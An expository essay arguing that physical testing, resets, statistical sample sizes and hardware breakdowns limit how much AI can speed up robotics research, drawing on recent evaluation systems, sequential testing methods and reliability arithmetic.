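# Physical testing cycles as a limit on automating robotics research

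## The claim and the research cycle it is about

Robotics is the study and construction of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. Robotics research moves through a testing cycle in which researchers propose a change to a robot or its software, make it, test it on hardware and use the result to decide what to try next. AI systems can already write much of the code in this cycle and suggest some of the changes. But a change that looks promising on a computer still has to work on a physical machine that carries weight, touches things and breaks. Several writers conclude that robotics will speed up much less than software research as AI takes over researchers' work.

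The whole cycle for a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can run on computers. A lab saves a copy of the network during training (a checkpoint), runs it on standard question sets and soon has a score. In *GigaWorld-1*, a study of simulated robot testing, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with robotics, where someone has to run the checkpoint on a physical robot many times and watch it throughout, while the robot can do nothing else. They cite a figure from OpenVLA, a 2024 robot control model, of 100 hours of human labor for 2,500 attempts, or about two and a half minutes per attempt.

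The speed-up has begun in software research. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at the AI company Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, though estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains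 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### One cycle for software, one for hardware

Robots today are usually controlled by a policy, a trained neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Suppose a table-clearing robot keeps dropping mugs whose handles point away from it. A researcher, human or AI, watches the recordings, guesses that the training examples contain too few such mugs, and rewrites the training code to give more weight to the examples that have them. These steps are thinking, while retraining the network is computing. Retraining may take hours or days, but more chips can shorten it and nobody has to touch a robot.

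Next, the new network has to run with the robot's own cameras, joints and gripper settings, which takes a surprising amount of programming. For *XPolicyLab*, a shared standard for running robot policies, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six engineers connect one well-known policy to a simulated test environment. The job took more than five hours from scratch, but only about thirty minutes when a coding agent followed a packaged procedure and the engineers wrote almost no code by hand.

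Then the physical work starts. A trial (many papers say "rollout") is one attempt by the robot at a task, from a set starting state to success or failure. Before the next trial, a person or a mechanism has to reset the scene by putting the mug back where it was. A station is one robot with its workspace, cameras and computer, and it runs one trial at a time. In the benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026), a full test of one policy, with ten trials on each of 18 tasks, took 202 minutes including resets, an average of 67 seconds per trial. The researcher then reads the results and goes back to thinking.

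The two measurements add up to roughly nine hours for connecting the policy and testing it on robots without the coding agent, and roughly four hours with it. The agent cut the software step to about a tenth of its original time, but the two steps together only to a little under half. These totals are rough because the engineers connected the policy to a simulator, though the same code also serves the physical robots. They also overstate the agent's benefit, because a team writes the connecting code once per policy design but must run 180 trials for every new checkpoint.

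More equipment would save some of those 202 minutes. Eighteen stations, each running one task, could finish in about eleven minutes. But the researcher still could not read the results before the trials end, or sensibly choose the next change before reading them. Time spent on steps that must wait for one another is serial time, and adding people or machines does not shorten it.

Hardware has a longer cycle. Suppose the mugs slip because the robot's fingertips cannot sense them. The team now needs a hardware revision, a new version of a physical part. Choosing a sensor and designing the fingertip take only thinking and computing, but making the part, waiting for components, assembling the hand and calibrating it are physical steps. The old policy has never received touch signals, so the team will probably have to retrain it, repeating the whole policy cycle within the hardware cycle. The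 most direct way to test whether the fingertip survives a month of heavy use takes a month. Testing ten copies at once gives more results but takes just as long.

In *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, Selvaraj and Kuosmanen (2026) examine each activity in robotics research to identify which parts already move at the speed of software.

| Activity | Their rating | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
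| Hardware design | Mostly slow, getting faster | Coding agents can now describe parts as code |
| Setup and maintenance | Slow, and will stay slow | Hundreds of research-grade parts must all work at once |
| Model training | Fast | It happens on computers, though only a few top labs have the data, chips and know-how |
| Data collection | Slow | Operators steer robots in real time, one recording at a time |
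| Reinforcement learning (practice with rewards) on trained models | Slow, soon the tightest constraint | It needs a fleet of robots gathering experience |

Selvaraj and Kuosmanen expect most researchers to write code, test checkpoints and run reinforcement learning rather than design hardware or train large models from scratch. Every round of that work needs a working robot. They say it usually takes days or weeks to get from a new checkpoint to a result on real robots, far longer than RoboDojo's three and a half hours, because someone has to run the machine and reset the scene after every attempt. They contrast Anthropic's report that its model wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged by mid-2026 with their own two-week wait for a replacement motor. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen founded Safe Robotics, which is building a fleet of robots on which other teams can test their policies, so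 they have a commercial reason to describe testing as the obstacle. They also offer no measurements to support their estimate of days or weeks. Their account is still plausible as a report from practitioners, since RoboDojo's time comes from a facility with a standardized reset procedure and working robots, which they say most teams lack.

### The argument

*And then we get the robots*, an essay in Inference Magazine, gives the fullest version of the claim. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research and progress feeds on itself, often assume that capable robots will follow soon after. The essay objects that a lab can check whether an automated AI researcher has improved entirely on a computer, while developing a better learning algorithm for robots requires expensive feedback from the physical world. The pace of AI research is therefore a poor guide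 to the pace of robotics.

The essay then argues that even a perfect policy would be limited by present-day robot hands. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one of the robot hands it cites has 17 tactile sensors. The British research agency ARIA is funding new touch-sensitive skins and artificial muscles, which the essay treats as a sample of the inventions still needed. AI could suggest sensor layouts or search for materials, but a simulation would be an "imperfect substitute" for seeing how a skin holds up under a month's intense use. The essay says that "very good AI should minimise, but not totally eliminate, iteration cycles", so the time needed to build prototypes would limit the pace of research. It acknowledges that this would no longer hold if physics simulation became good enough for hardware design to happen entirely in software.

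Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. Progress in robotics needs physical tests.
2. The number of tests per month does not depend on the number of researchers.
3. Each test yields a limited amount of information.
4. Simulation cannot fully stand in for physical tests.
5. Therefore, adding AI researchers cannot speed up robotics without limit.

A commenter under the essay disputes the need for physical tests, which looks like the safest of these. People learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. The commenter argues that an AI produced by an intelligence explosion should do at least as well, and could then pilot any robot directly, without a research program to train a policy for each. If that is right, much of the policy cycle would disappear, but the hardware cycle would remain. AI also has yet to acquire this skill. In August 2026, the best policy on RoboDojo's physical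 leaderboard completed 12.8% of its trials.

In the short run, the number of tests does not depend on the number of researchers. According to *RoboWorld* (2026), a paper on learned simulators, real-world testing is limited by hardware availability, safety, human oversight and physical access. A thousand extra AI researchers on a server would not directly ease any of these limits. A lab with plenty of one resource also cannot always substitute it for another. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that robot time, human time, energy and resets must be counted separately because they are not interchangeable. Over a few years, though, more researchers can lead to more tests, because they can build stations that need fewer people. *ScaleEvals* (2026), which does without resets, and *ENPIRE* (2026), in which coding agents run experiments on real robots,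 are early examples.

A trial scored only as success or failure carries at most one bit of information. On Chen and colleagues' physical leaderboard, three of the top ten policies each succeeded in three of 180 trials, so success rates cannot rank them against each other. Points for partial progress separate them somewhat, which suggests that the information per trial is limited but depends on how the trial is scored. Resets add noise because, as Han and colleagues note, returning a robot to the same pose may not restore the temperature of its motors or the condition of the objects. Small samples are normal in the field. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) observes that many published results rest on few trials per task, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) works with a budget of 100 trials.

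The latter paper also calls real-robot evaluation the gold standard, because simulators still get some of the visuals and physics wrong. Chen and colleagues found that rankings on physical robots only partly matched rankings in simulation. The policy π0.5 came fifth in simulation and first on the robots, although the two lists do not cover the same policies. They conclude that the cost of a physical trial "currently binds progress". The word "currently" matters because the argument holds only if simulation keeps falling short as AI researchers improve it.

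Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if each advance also requires some minimum number of physical tests, however clever the researcher. The argument's proponents rarely state this assumption. Without it, better reasoning could keep halving the number of tests needed for each advance, and a fixed supply of tests would set no upper limit on progress.

### A ceiling, diminishing returns, or a delay

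People who make this argument mean different things by it. On the strictest reading, research has a maximum speed that no amount of thinking can raise. *When Bits Hit Atoms*, an essay on AI in the physical world, comes close to this position. It holds that "real-world wall time cannot be hacked or gamed" and that any contact with reality will always become the bottleneck. For example, if a three-hour shopping trip consists of two hours on horseback and one hour in the store, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes. Even an infinitely fast car would leave the hour in the store, so the trip can never be more than three times as fast.

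The example comes from *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where it introduces a case against the strict reading. The page concedes that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, but argues that thinking can replace some experiments. Old data may already contain the answer, many quick, unreliable tests run in parallel can replace one slow, reliable test, and an engineer unsure which of two theories is true can build a device that works either way. Engineers already replace some testing with thought when they build space probes, which they plan far more carefully than software because a failed launch costs so much.

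If this is right, the limit is one of diminishing returns, where each further increase in thinking helps less than the last. How quickly the returns fall for robots is an empirical question that the page's examples do not settle. Its example of intelligent people clearing bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project, which used improved methods and equipment to finish a fifteen-year plan two years early. Those gains came more from measuring faster than from replacing measurement with reasoning.

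The weakest reading is that physical testing only causes a delay. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, expects physical automation to start later than the automation of thinking and to run more slowly at first. Some technologies might not accelerate until there is more physical infrastructure for running experiments, but once robots can build robots, that infrastructure grows by itself. The note guesses that the robot population could double in about a year at first, and eventually in days or weeks. Another commenter under the Inference Magazine essay, quoting an earlier post on the blog *Dynomight*, describes a similar process in which humans move the materials at first and the loop gradually speeds up until it no longer needs them. Both accounts assume robots good enough to do the factory work. How quickly research can produce such robots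 is the question in dispute, so neither account establishes how long the delay would be.

Software research is a partial precedent because it also has to wait for experiments. Most of the AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that a doubling of speed that isn't held back by a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck views for software, though a shortage could still limit progress later. This should also lower confidence in a low, hard ceiling for robotics, but only somewhat, because a robotics lab has to build, staff and repair more test stations to run more experiments, while a software lab can add chips.

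### Tests and training data

Robotics also has a shortage of training data, which is a separate problem from the limit set by physical testing. The Inference Magazine essay, like much writing on the subject, discusses both without distinguishing them. Training data are the recordings from which a policy learns, while researchers use tests to find out whether a change helped. Language models could start from an enormous stock of text, but robots had nothing comparable. To produce such data, Google once ran a room of robot arms around the clock, which it later closed, and others pay people to steer robots by remote control.

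Money relieves the shortage of data fairly directly. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, one of the policies in the XPolicyLab collection, learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, and next year's policy can learn from the same recordings. Test results go out of date much faster, because they describe one checkpoint and the next one needs new trials. An AI researcher who invents a training method that needs a tenth of the data eases the data shortage but still has to test the method on a robot.

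The REAL-I Challenge, a competition at the 2026 robotics conference ICRA, comes close to separating the two. Teams worked with a fixed budget of training data, so nobody could win by collecting more. Choices such as which demonstrations to discard and which checkpoint to submit still made a substantial difference on the physical robot, but real trials were too costly and too sparse to guide those choices. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), the paper on the competition's lessons, calls evaluation perhaps the most important open problem.

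The shortages do overlap in reinforcement learning on real robots, where a policy improves through its own attempts and the same trial can supply both a score and training data. But a team that wants an independent measurement still has to reserve some trials only for testing, which leaves less station time for practice.

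## Testing a robot's control software: time per trial and number of trials

The station time needed to compare two policies is the time per trial multiplied by the number of trials. Recent systems have removed nearly all the human labor from a trial but have cut the time it occupies the robot by only about a third. The number of trials must be large enough for a statistically reliable comparison, and distinguishing a good policy from a slightly better one takes far more trials than most robotics papers report.

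### Where the time in a trial goes

A trial consists of a reset, the robot's attempt at the task (execution) and scoring. A reset always delays the next attempt, but scoring doesn't have to, because a person or a program can score a video of the trial while the next one runs.

The robot's movements set a minimum time for each trial. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a Toyota Research Institute team tested policies that sent a robot ten commands a second. The policy planned 16 commands at a time, and the arms carried out the first eight before the policy planned again from a new observation. A faster chip shortens the planning, but eight commands still take 0.8 seconds to carry out. The team could have sped up the arms, but a cup that slides safely at one speed may tip over at another, so the trial would no longer measure the same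 behavior.

Trials are slow partly because large policies take a long time to compute, as Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) mention in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, and better chips would help with that. But execution also takes longer as robots take on harder work. In one of the Toyota tasks, the robot has to core an apple, pull a knife from a holder, unsheathe it, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away. If a household task takes ten minutes, a station can run at most six trials an hour, even with instant resets.

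### Testing without resets

*ScaleEvals*, a system that NVIDIA researchers presented at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, avoids resets because it doesn't need a particular starting scene. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, generates a task that the robot could attempt with the objects already on the table, such as putting the banana on the green plate. It also estimates the difficulty, sets a time limit of 30 to 120 seconds, and writes a few yes-or-no questions for partial credit, such as whether the robot picked up the banana. The policy then attempts the task, and a second model answers the questions from a video of the attempt. The next task starts with the objects wherever the policy left them.

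People still set up the scene and handle problems. Acrylic barriers keep the objects within the robot's reach, and the station messages an operator if the arm develops a fault. Because the policies face different tasks, the software pairs trials that involve the same kind of movement, the same object and about the same difficulty. In each pair, the policy that got further receives the larger share of a win. The software then converts these results into ratings, much as chess organizations rate players.

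With ScaleEvals, active human time per 100 trials fell from four hours to five minutes, so each hour of human work yielded 48 times as many trials. Each station's hourly output rose much less, from 14.8 trials with an operator resetting and scoring to 23.0, or 1.55 times as many.

The two gains differ so much because removing the operator doesn't remove the robot's working time, and the automation adds steps. The average trial still took 157 seconds, down from 243. Since the longest time limit was 120 seconds, at least 37 of those seconds went to something other than the attempt, such as inventing tasks, retrying failed ideas and running safety checks. Faster models could shrink this overhead. With no overhead, a station running every trial to its time limit would complete 30 of the longest or 120 of the shortest trials an hour.

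Saving labor also makes it possible to test at night. An operator working an eight-hour shift at the manual rate completes about 118 trials. ScaleEvals running around the clock would complete 552, or 4.7 times as many, mostly because of the longer hours.

That figure assumes someone is available to help. During one run of 530 trials, people had to intervene five times, or about once every 4.6 hours of testing. If every such problem stopped the station until morning, an unattended 16-hour night would yield only about four and a half hours of testing on average. The daily total would then be roughly 290 trials, 2.4 times the manual figure. One person on call could prevent most of this loss at many stations, since at five minutes of work per 100 trials, it would take around 50 stations to occupy that person full-time.

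The automatic grader agreed with human graders on 90.7% of 1,454 yes-or-no questions, but that figure overstates its reliability. When it answered yes, people agreed only two thirds of the time. This and the other published error rates imply that the robots reached only about 18% of the milestones, so a grader that always answered no would have agreed with people 82% of the time. Correcting the grades by hand lowered every policy's score but didn't change the order of the five policies. The grader therefore seems good enough for ranking these policies, but its scores don't reliably measure how often robots succeed.

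The ranking also largely agreed with a separate manual test of up to 40 trials per policy. Only the bottom two policies swapped places, and ScaleEvals had rated them almost equally, at 1456 and 1453, with a standard error of 16 points on each. The researchers also used recorded trials with similar movements and objects to predict how three policies would rank on ten new instructions, and 240 further trials confirmed the full order on nine of them. One policy was better at placing objects and another at rotating them, which a single average would have hidden.

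ScaleEvals can't show how a policy performs from a chosen starting position. Its designers recommend using it to screen policies before a controlled manual test. It also suits only tasks that leave the robot something to do next. The system excludes pouring, cutting and folding because its single-arm robot can't manage them, but even a more capable robot would need a person to replace anything a task uses up, such as eggs that it cracks.

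### Automatic resets and cheaper stations

When the starting scene matters, a machine can try to restore it. AutoEval, a 2025 system, trains a reset policy and a program that detects success for each task. This works for single-step tasks, which tend to end in only a few ways. A longer task can fail at any step. If a robot has to open a drawer, put a lemon inside and close it, the trial may end with the lemon on the table, in the drawer or somewhere in between, and each ending needs a different reset.

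*From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) describes HALTER, a system for such tasks. It learns small reset skills, such as opening the drawer or returning the lemon to its plate, from 30 to 50 demonstrations each. It tracks where the objects are throughout the trial, because no camera can see a lemon inside a closed drawer. A language model uses this record to score the attempt and choose a sequence of skills to restore the scene, then checks the result.

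In 100 trials on four tasks, HALTER restored the scene 76 times and AutoEval 52 times. On three new tasks with the same objects, HALTER restored the scene 75% of the time without further training, while AutoEval did so 1% of the time because its reset policy had learned only the old sequence. These tasks were harder than those AutoEval was designed for. ENPIRE, in which coding agents run the experiments, also resets scenes automatically, but prepares each reset for a task fixed in advance.

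HALTER cut operator time per 100 trials from 88 minutes to 24, and AutoEval cut it to 44. But both made each cycle slower, from 53 seconds by hand to 104 with AutoEval and 121 with HALTER. These times probably leave out the attempt itself, since Jiang and colleagues also count 53 seconds for one manual reset. Either way, a robot arm tidies a table about half as fast as a person does. Jiang and colleagues reply that operators are scarcer than robot time. That is a fair description of a university lab today, but a lab that had automated its human work would next be limited by robot time. HALTER also needed help in a quarter of its trials, so it couldn't run overnight unattended.

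A cheaper approach is to keep a human operator and buy more robots. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) used stations built around small, partly 3D-printed arms, with parts costing $359 for one arm or $477 for two. One operator ran three stations, resetting and scoring each trial by hand. The team later estimated that resetting and scoring took about ten seconds of active work per trial, though the operator also watched all three stations in the meantime. They collected 2,520 trials this way and discarded two because of reset mistakes.

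Testing on that scale caused problems. A carton of eye drops and a velcro cable fastener wore out during the tests, which may have changed the difficulty of those tasks. A camera on one station was out of position for six of the seven policies. Each task also ran on only one station, so nobody yet knows whether two supposedly identical stations would give the same success rate. A lab that wants to spread a comparison of two policies over 50 stations has to find that out first, or give both policies equal time on every station.

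| Set-up | Reset method | Active human time per 100 trials | Station time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ScaleEvals*, manual baseline | By hand | 240 minutes | 243 seconds |
| *ScaleEvals* | No reset | 5 minutes | 157 seconds |
| Manual baseline of Jiang and colleagues | By hand | 88 minutes | 53 seconds, probably without the attempt |
| AutoEval, as tested by Jiang and colleagues | One learned reset policy per task | 44 minutes | 104 seconds, probably without the attempt |
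| HALTER | Learned skills in a planned order | 24 minutes | 121 seconds, probably without the attempt |
| *ArmnetBench v0.1* | By hand, three stations per operator | About 17 minutes (estimate) | Not reported |
| *RoboDojo* | By hand, standardized procedure | Not reported | 67 seconds |

*RoboDojo* ran 180 trials in 202 minutes, or about 53 an hour, with people still involved. That is more than twice the rate of ScaleEvals, although the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. RoboDojo fixes the robot setup, workspace layout, lighting and reset procedure in advance. Part of ScaleEvals' advantage over its own manual baseline may therefore reflect a slow baseline, and organizing a test bench well can speed up trials as much as automating it.

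### How many trials a comparison needs

A policy that succeeds in six trials out of ten may be no better than one that succeeds in five. Luck alone could easily produce the difference. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of trials needed to tell two success rates apart:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of trials for each policy, and p₁ and p₂ are the policies' true success rates. The number a depends on the risk the researcher accepts of finding a difference that isn't there. A 5% risk, known as 5% significance, gives a = 1.96. The number b depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% power, b = 0.84.

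Suppose the old policy succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 60%. The first term is 2.80², or about 7.85, and the second is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. Dividing their product by 0.10² gives about 385 trials per policy, or 770 in all. That takes about 33 station-hours at ScaleEvals' 23 trials an hour, or 52 at the manual rate of 14.8.

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Station-hours for both policies, at 23 trials an hour |
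|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 3 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 8 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 33 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | 136 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. This matters for automated research because many small improvements can add up to a large one, but confirming each one takes many trials. For the ten-minute household task, the 770 trials would take at least 128 station-hours. These figures are for measuring average success, and ruling out rare failures takes many more trials.

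When an AI researcher proposes more ideas, each one needs more trials to test reliably. If it proposes 100 changes and none makes any difference, about five will still appear to at 5% significance, and half of those will look like improvements. Using a threshold of 0.05% for each comparison lowers the risk of any false alarm to about 5%, but detecting a 10-point gap then takes 916 trials per policy instead of 385. A sensible lab would first screen the ideas with a few trials each and use the strict test only on those that do well, at the risk of discarding some good ones.

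### What researchers do in practice

According to Snyder and colleagues, robotics researchers usually run between 10 and 60 trials of each policy in each setting. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* puts the usual number below 15 per task. By the formula above, 60 trials per policy give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 24 points. With 10 trials per policy, the gap must be about 47 points for the same chance of detection, though the formula is only a rough guide for such small samples.

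Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers and found that only 70 stated how many trials a success rate was based on. The papers also define success differently. One requires the hand to hold an object ten centimeters above a table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation, so their success rates wouldn't be comparable even with a large number of trials.

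The Toyota study, one of the most careful exceptions, used 1,800 real trials to test whether training a policy on many tasks first makes it better at a particular task later. The team ran 50 trials for every combination of task, policy and test condition. The people running the robots didn't know which policy was in control. They tried every policy in random order on each starting scene, so that a change in the light, for example, wouldn't favor one of them. A see-through image of the desired scene, laid over the live camera view, helped them put each object back in the same place. Other staff then rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 trials run over the whole project, including earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases.

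Even so, 50 trials often weren't enough to show a clear difference. On five complicated real-world tasks, the policies with broad training had a clearly higher success rate on only two. The team concluded that there is a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise", because it could detect its own effects only with unusually large samples and careful statistics. Matching the scenes made the comparison fairer but slowed each trial.

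After the study's robot tests, the team found an error in the code that scaled the training data for the broadly trained policies. They didn't repeat the robot experiments because real-world testing required so many resources. Instead, they ran a smaller check in simulation, where the corrected version did about the same under normal conditions and better under changed ones.

The team also acknowledges that training involves randomness, so the same recipe can produce a better policy in one run and a worse one in the next. To learn which of two recipes is better, a researcher therefore has to train and test several checkpoints from each. More trials of the same checkpoints would only have shown more reliably which checkpoint was better.

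### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

If a new policy wins nearly every early trial, finishing all 385 planned trials wastes robot time. But researchers can't run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop when the result favors them. Each test is another chance for a false positive, so the overall risk of one rises above the intended 5%. The risk also rises when a researcher runs 50 trials, finds nothing conclusive and adds another 20.

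Sequential tests allow for repeated looks from the start. STEP, the method from Snyder and colleagues, works like this for trials scored as success or failure:

1. The researcher chooses a maximum number of trials per policy, say 200, and an acceptable risk of a false result, say 5%.
2. A program goes through the scores that the contest could reach, such as 11 successes for the old policy and 18 for the new one after 20 trials each. It works out how likely each score would be if the policies were equally good, and repeats this for many success rates because nobody knows the true one.
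3. The program marks the least likely scores as stopping points, until it has used up the allowed risk. STEP spreads the risk evenly over the test, so with these settings each round adds 0.025 percentage points.
4. The researcher runs one trial of each policy, updates the score and stops if it is a marked one. If the test reaches 200 trials per policy without stopping, the result is undecided.

The calculations in steps 2 and 3 happen before the first trial and use no robot time. In a towel-folding experiment, an early checkpoint succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later one in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen, which is less than half the number run.

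The savings were much smaller when the policies had similar success rates. In two experiments on placing a carrot on a plate, the rates were 59% against 68%, and 68% against 76%, and 100 trials per policy were not enough to decide either comparison. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if these were the true rates, a researcher would have to allow for 500 trials of each policy. The fixed-sample formula gives about 450 and 490. Stopping early saves trials when an improvement is large, but confirming a small improvement still takes hundreds of trials.

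### Getting more out of each trial

Graded scores, which give points for partial progress, can separate policies with similar success rates, as on *RoboDojo*'s leaderboard. The Toyota team divided its tasks into milestones. The average share of milestones reached separated the policies on four of the five complicated tasks, compared with two for the success rate.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test for such scores, called N-SCORE. Every trial gets a score between 0 and 1. The method starts with an evidence total of 1, and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

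1 + w × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it using only earlier trials. The total grows if the new policy does better and shrinks if it does worse. At 5% significance, the researcher stops and declares the new policy better once the total reaches 20 (1 divided by 0.05).

The threshold follows from treating the total as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting on the new policy. If that policy is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. This limit covers the whole series of bets, so the researcher can check the total after every pair.

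Suppose w is 0.5 and the new policy always reaches 80% of the milestones while the old one reaches 40%. Each pair multiplies the total by 1.2, and the test ends after 17 pairs. With a steady lead of only 10 percentage points, each pair multiplies the total by 1.05, and the test takes 62 pairs. Real scores vary, and pairs in which the old policy does better reduce the total, so actual tests with the same average lead take longer.

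Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to the Toyota team's recorded trials. In simulation, it needed 598 trials instead of the 2,000 in the fixed batches, or 70% fewer. On real robots, it needed 286 instead of 500, or 43% fewer. STEP, which uses only success and failure, needed 376 real trials and left three of the five comparisons undecided, while N-SCORE left one. An older sequential method that also used graded scores needed 260 real trials, so most of the gain on real robots seems to come from the finer scoring rather than from N-SCORE's formula.

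Graded scores can rank policies differently from success rates, though. In the manual tests for *ScaleEvals*, one version of NVIDIA's GR00T policy fully succeeded in 12.5% of trials and reached 34% of the milestones on average. A newer version succeeded in 10% but reached 44%. The difference in success is a single trial out of 40, so it may be luck. But a buyer who needs finished jobs and a researcher looking for signs of progress could reasonably prefer different policies. A lenient grader that overrates one policy more than the other can also lead to a wrong conclusion that looks well supported.

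Researchers can also choose more informative trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* varied the object's position, the height of the table and the camera angle. After each trial, a statistical model predicted how the policy would do in every untried combination, and the next trial used the combination that would reduce the uncertainty most. This typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 compared with choosing at random. However, the method maps the strengths and weaknesses of one policy and doesn't test whether another is better. Another option is to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, if the simulator is accurate enough.

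These savings don't simply multiply. STEP and N-SCORE both assume that trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the next. In ScaleEvals, a policy that knocks a cup into a corner makes its own next task harder. Alternating between policies reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it, and worn objects or hot motors can cause similar dependence at any station. Parallel testing also limits the savings from stopping early, which works best when results arrive one pair at a time. A lab that runs 50 pairs at once may find that five would have been enough.

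Even if the savings combined, a single station could still make only a few comparisons. If N-SCORE's 43% saving on real robots also applied to the comparison between success rates of 50% and 60%, that comparison would take about 440 trials instead of 770. A ScaleEvals station running day and night, with someone on call, could then make roughly five such comparisons every four days.

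## Breakdowns, repairs and new hardware versions

At a station that tests policies day and night, a robot with a hundred parts will break down every few days, even if each part runs for more than a year on average before it fails. The research time lost depends mostly on how long the lab waits for a repair. Spare parts can shorten that wait, but learning how a robot wears out requires running the same robot for a long time, and adding more robots doesn't shorten this.

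### Why a robot fails more often than its parts

Engineers measure reliability as the mean time between failures, the average running time before something breaks down. A part that lasts 10,000 hours on average fails at a rate of 1/10,000 per hour. If any failed part stops the robot and the parts fail independently, their rates add up. For a robot with 100 such parts, the total is

100 × 1/10,000 = 1/100 per hour

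so the robot breaks down every 100 hours on average. Making half of the parts perfectly reliable would only raise that to 200 hours.

If a robot averages 100 hours between breakdowns and its failure rate stays constant, its chance of running for t hours without a breakdown is e^(−t/100). Confirming an improvement from 50% to 60% success took about 33 station-hours at the ScaleEvals rate, so this robot would have a 28% chance of breaking down before the comparison ended.

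A repair in the middle of an experiment can also change the robot. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compared two practice conditions on a hobby-grade arm whose wrist link was re-seated after one session of each. Under the first condition, the arm succeeded 81% of the time before the repair, then 75% and 80% in two later sessions. Under the second, its success rate went from 71% to 60%. The first condition had the higher success rate both before and after the repair, though five sessions were too few to establish a real difference. If the researchers had finished one condition before starting the other, they couldn't have separated the effect of the repair from the effect of the practice.

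### Waiting for repairs

Availability is the share of time a machine is in working order:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + time out of action)

A robot that breaks down after every 100 hours of operation is usable about 68% of the time if each repair takes two days (100 / (100 + 48)). If each repair requires a two-week wait for a part, that falls to about 23% (100 / (100 + 336)).

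| Time out of action per breakdown | Availability | Robots needed to keep ten working on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 11 |
| 2 days | 68% | 15 |
| 2 weeks | 23% | 44 |

These figures assume that the robot runs nonstop whenever it is in working order. Running around the clock instead of eight hours a day triples the hours available for testing, but the robot also breaks down in a third of the time. Total testing time rises by a factor of 2.4 with two-day repairs, and by only 1.5 with two-week waits. A lab with slow repairs therefore gains much less from automating its night shift.

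Most of a two-week outage is spent waiting. An expert took an average of 5 minutes and 8 seconds to take apart and reassemble each of five representative joints of *ISyHand* (2025), a low-cost robot hand. Finding the fault takes extra time, but Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reports that its alert system can identify a cause within minutes. If the right part is in stock, it is plausible to repair a breakdown in an hour.

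Large labs have an advantage in repairs because their robots can share spare parts. Suppose a lab with one robot keeps one spare of each of the robot's 100 parts and reorders after every use, with delivery taking two weeks. It will lack a needed part only if the same part fails again before the new one arrives, which happens in about 3% of breakdowns. If ten robots share that stock, the figure rises to 29%, but a second spare of each part brings it below 5%. Ten robots therefore need two sets of spares rather than ten.

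Spare parts and spare robots don't help much against a fault that stops every robot at once. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which considers fleets of repair robots in space, multiplies a fleet's availability by 1 − q, where q is the probability of such a fault. If spares have raised availability to 99.95%, a q of only 0.1% brings it back below 99.9%. In a lab, a bad software update or a faulty batch of motors could have the same effect.

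### Measured breakdowns

Detailed fault records for a whole fleet are rare. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots practiced packaging phones for a day while operators reset the scenes and judged the attempts. The researchers recorded 30 faults in 660 robot-hours. Nine were in hardware such as joints, batteries and sensors, or one per 73 robot-hours, which is not far from the 100 hours in the worked example. But the median hardware fault lasted 8 minutes and the longest 72, so all faults together took up only 1.3% of robot time. Other pauses, including resets, took up far more, since on average only 65 of the 96 robots were executing the task at any moment.

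Faults had so little effect partly because the software restarted only the affected robot. A fault event began somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes. If one robot's fault stops the whole fleet, the fleet's failure rate is the sum of the individual robots' rates. The researchers calculated that if each event had stopped all 96 robots for ten minutes, the fleet would have completed 74% as many attempts.

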